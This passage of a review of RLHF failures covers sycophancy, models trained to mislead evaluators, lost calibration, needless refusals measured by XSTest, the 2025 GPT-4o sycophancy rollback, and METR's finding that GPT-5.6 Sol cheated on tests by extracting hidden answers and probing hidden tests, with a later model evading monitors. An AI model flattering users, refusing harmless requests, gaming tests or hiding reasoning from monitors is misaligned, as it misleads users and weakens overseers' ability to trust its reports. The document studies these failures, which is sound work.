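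The study separates the stages better than earlier work, but it tests DPO rather than RLHF with PPO. Its main models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature but no tests of whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Users may disagree about whether an assistant that reconsiders after a polite objection is servile or open-minded, but if it abandons a correct answer for no reason, the result is wrong whatever they think of it.

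Sycophancy counts as persistent. It was also the reason OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Users can sometimes notice flattery. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training also produces errors that people don't notice. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Each started from a supervised model, so comparing it before and after PPO isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

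In the question-answering task, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

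The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and the programmers had 10 minutes. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

| Measure | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
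| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so most of the increase in approval did not reflect better answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the result.

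Before RLHF, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterward, its invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. RLHF also made model-written programs harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

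Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had become careless. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

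The programming result is easier to dispute. The group chose its reward to resemble the evaluators' habit of writing two or three simple tests. A model rewarded for passing simple tests will unsurprisingly learn to pass them, but this doesn't show that a reward model trained on human preferences would teach the same behavior. The group replies that its reward matched human judgments well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people.

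The reading task also gave people little time to check answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. Real labelers may hurry too, but a laboratory that gave them more time or better tools might see a smaller effect. Llama 2, the base for the question-answering model, was also built to read up to 4,096 tokens at once, so it may not have seen all of some passages. A model that sees only part of a passage is unlikely to become much more accurate, so persuasion is the easier way for it to earn reward.

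The experiment with the general reward model is the most relevant to practice, because developers train on Chatbot Arena votes. It used a small model from 2023, so the figures may not apply to current assistants. It also doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns approval, and in this task a convincing argument earned it whether or not the argument was true.

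Such errors may be difficult to detect automatically. The group tried a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but the group's probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained programming model.

### Better generalization, less variety

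*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarization and instruction following. Models trained with RLHF performed better on inputs unlike the training data, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar. But their outputs were considerably less varied.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts such a loss. In the college-admissions example, an 80–20 split between labelers was enough to nearly eliminate one kind of answer.

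Less variety does no harm when a question has one right answer, but it matters for fiction or brainstorming. It also weakens best-of-N sampling, because choosing among near-identical answers gains little.

Yao and colleagues measured a related narrowing in newer models. On multiple-choice questions, post-training increased the top answer's lead over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty. The released models typically gave their top answer a probability of 89% or more, well above their accuracy. The lead grew at every stage for OLMo 2 and during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO for Tülu 3, so preference training isn't the only cause. These tests measure confidence in a single letter, which may be a poor guide to variety in longer text.

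### Overused words

Chatbots' vocabulary also lost variety, and they became known for words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, the base model and the finished assistant, and had each continue the text. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the assistant used it 51.4 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

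To test whether human preferences could explain this, Juzek and Ward generated many versions of each abstract and picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that contained many of the suspect words and one that contained few. They recruited 400 people from Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, because companies often hire labelers there. Participants preferred the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

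On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a reward gap of about 0.1. Training could turn such a slight preference into a strong tendency, as in the earlier example of lists. But the evidence for the preference is weak. The preference looks significant in a simple test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but the paper's other analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. That puts the result only 1.5 standard errors from 50%. Participants also tended to reject versions containing "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most.

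Comparing the two Llama models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either, because the assistant had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that these are unlikely causes, but testing a model immediately before and after its preference stage would be more convincing. They point out that OLMo and Falcon would now suit such a test, since their developers have published several versions.

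## What happened in deployed products

A product incident shows that a failure got past a company's training and testing. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, because people mostly share striking examples, or which stage of training caused it, because companies often change their data, reward signals and built-in instructions at the same time. Developers' explanations can fill some of these gaps, but few include measurements.

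### ChatGPT's faults at launch

OpenAI trained ChatGPT much as it had trained InstructGPT, but its human trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. In its launch notes, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as reminders that it was a language model. The company blamed its trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive, as well as overoptimization, for which it cited Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. This is a plausible explanation for the length bias, but OpenAI published no measurements, so the notes don't show how much each cause contributed.

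The notes also explain why false but plausible answers were hard to prevent. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. In written examples, the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the trainer knows. If a trainer correctly answers a question that the model can't, imitating that answer teaches the model to sound sure of things it doesn't know.

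### GPT-4's lost calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, before and after post-training. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but its calibration was significantly worse after post-training. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model had probably not forgotten the answers. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning rather than other post-training steps.

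A likely cause, according to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), is that reinforcement learning encourages a model to concentrate its probability on the answers people prefer, even when the right answer is uncertain. Suppose a pretrained model accurately gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 points higher and the KL penalty's coefficient, β, is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds by e², or about 7.4. The model's confidence rises to about 95%, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time.

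Tian and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities were generally less well calibrated after RLHF. They then asked released assistants to state their confidence in words or numbers. The table shows GPT-4's calibration error, where 0 is perfect. The first column uses the model's own probabilities, estimated from ten sampled answers, and the others use the probabilities it stated.

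| Questions | Repeated sampling | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was usually more accurate, so GPT-4 still had useful information about its own uncertainty. Asking for four guesses helped a great deal on the questions about science and misconceptions, though the error on misconceptions remained large. The method worked less consistently for Claude 1 and Llama 2.

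Developers can also correct the probabilities directly with temperature scaling, which raises each one to the same power and rescales them to add up to 1. In the example above, a power of 0.3 brings 95% back to about 70%. Developers need questions with known answers to choose the power, and one power can't fit every question if training distorted the probabilities for some more than others. In tests on open models, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that temperature scaling and fine-tuning designed for calibration both produced better calibration than DPO alone.

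*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that ordinary training still damages calibration because developers rarely measure it. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same score of zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. For the effect of RLHF, the paper relies on OpenAI's GPT-4 report, so it adds little new evidence about current products. The newer open models that Yao and colleagues tested were also more confident than accurate, which is better evidence that the problem continues. Lost calibration therefore counts as a persistent failure, even though an easy correction exists.

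### Refusing harmless questions

An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, saying it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". OpenAI said that such overcaution can arise when labelers' instructions aren't specific enough. It addressed the problem with rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that use a written rubric to sort the answers of the model being trained into categories such as a clear refusal, a rambling refusal, disallowed content and a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. Anthropic's early harmlessness data had lacked the second incentive. The finished GPT-4 warned about smoking and then suggested places to buy cheaper cigarettes.

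For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe questions for comparison. They read every answer themselves and counted it as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with helping. They tested some models with and without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation.

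| Model | Safe questions, full refusal | Safe questions, partial refusal | Unsafe questions, full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions about violence or crime in a clearly safe setting, such as a video game. Meta removed the prompt after this and other criticism. Without it, the model fully refused fewer than half as many safe questions and still didn't fully comply with any unsafe ones. Much of the overcaution therefore came from the prompt rather than the training.

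Röttger and colleagues attributed the remaining refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. If "kill" appears mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, a model can learn to refuse any request containing it. This explanation fits the errors, but the researchers couldn't check it because Meta had not published the training data. They also noted that some overcaution may be worthwhile, because a model that refuses, for instance, to describe a massacre for a television script is harder to trick with a fictional setting.

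Llama 2 was overcautious even though it had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. GPT-4 did much better overall but still fully refused 52% of harmless questions about fictional characters' private information.

Needless refusals count as reduced, although the evidence on newer products comes mainly from developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and handles harmful requests more safely. Its tests differ from XSTest, so they don't show how much Astra would improve on the 2023 scores. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult benchmarks don't represent average use.

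### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

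OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

According to the second account, OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behavior. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

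OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how two acceptable changes can combine badly. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If one new signal gets 25% of the weight, the honest answer still leads:

0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.175

If both get 25%, the flattering answer leads:

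0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05

Suppose also that the reference model gives each answer half the time. At a β of 0.05, the best policy would give the honest answer 97% of the time with one new signal, but only 27% of the time with both.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no runs that left out one change at a time. The thumbs ratings are a likely cause because user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The role of memory is less certain because OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

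### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. They covered math, coding, personality and general usefulness, but no evaluation that OpenAI used to make release decisions specifically measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. It looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the update.

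Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The update had good test results, and OpenAI released it despite these doubts because users had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then made several changes to its release process:

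- Problems with behavior, including deception and personality, can now block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good.
- Sycophancy tests became part of the deployment process.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

### What was already known

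The A/B tests repeated a mistake that Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had warned about in 2019, when they called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose feedback trained it. In 2025, thumbs ratings were both a reward signal and one of the measures in the tests. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings can both make a model more flattering and improve its test results.

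Sycophancy was also a known risk. Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that people comparing responses favor those that agree with the user. OpenAI said it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance. But this research was not yet part of its release process.

After a bug in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues proposed letting any labeler stop a training run. OpenAI's expert testers could raise concerns in 2025, but the company gave more weight to quantitative results.

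Other parts of the episode were newer. Laboratories had mostly relied on paid labelers who followed instructions, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users judging answers to their own questions. A user can like each reply and still be worse off after weeks of encouragement, and ratings of single replies won't capture that harm. OpenAI also said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Frequent updates made testing harder, because developers had to test changes in combination as well as separately.

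Since 2017, researchers had used fresh feedback to correct outdated reward models. The GPT-4o update showed that fresh feedback can also introduce a new bias, even when it comes from the product's intended users.

### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI later added tests for emotional reliance and mental health to its evaluations of GPT-5. A language model checks the answers for content that OpenAI's policies prohibit. These tests cover some of the harm sycophancy can cause, but an assistant could pass them and still praise a bad essay.

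An independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface and reinforced users' delusions less. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, but the updated models still showed substantial levels of harmful behavior. Conversations with similar average scores also developed very differently from turn to turn, so an average can hide a conversation that steadily gets worse.

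The auditors tested the same API endpoint (the address through which other software reaches a model) twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed. An audit can therefore go out of date without any visible change to the product.

Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy for Claude Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6, and slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. One change didn't necessarily cause the other, but together they show why a test for flattery alone isn't enough, since a model could do well on it by criticizing everything. Anthropic's later model, Claude Opus 5, had the company's best overall result on an automated audit of behavior, but that result combines many kinds of behavior and is weak evidence about flattery in particular.

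Recent evidence suggests that newer assistants flatter less than the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Sycophancy still counts as a persistent failure because the independent audit found it in updated products.

### Cheating on tests in 2026

Models also exploit measures other than learned rewards. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

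Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, METR's standard method
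- 71 hours if METR left those attempts out
- over 270 hours if cheating counted as success

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The 95% confidence interval for the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

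The result is good evidence that Goodhart's law applies to test scores as well as to learned rewards. It doesn't show that RLHF caused the cheating, since METR doesn't link the cheating to a reward model trained on human preferences. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its system card.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such behavior, but warned that fewer visible problems in a later model could mean that it had learned to avoid detection. This makes OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But it was also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers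 instructed it to. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that asked for it, but some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehavior that the monitors missed.
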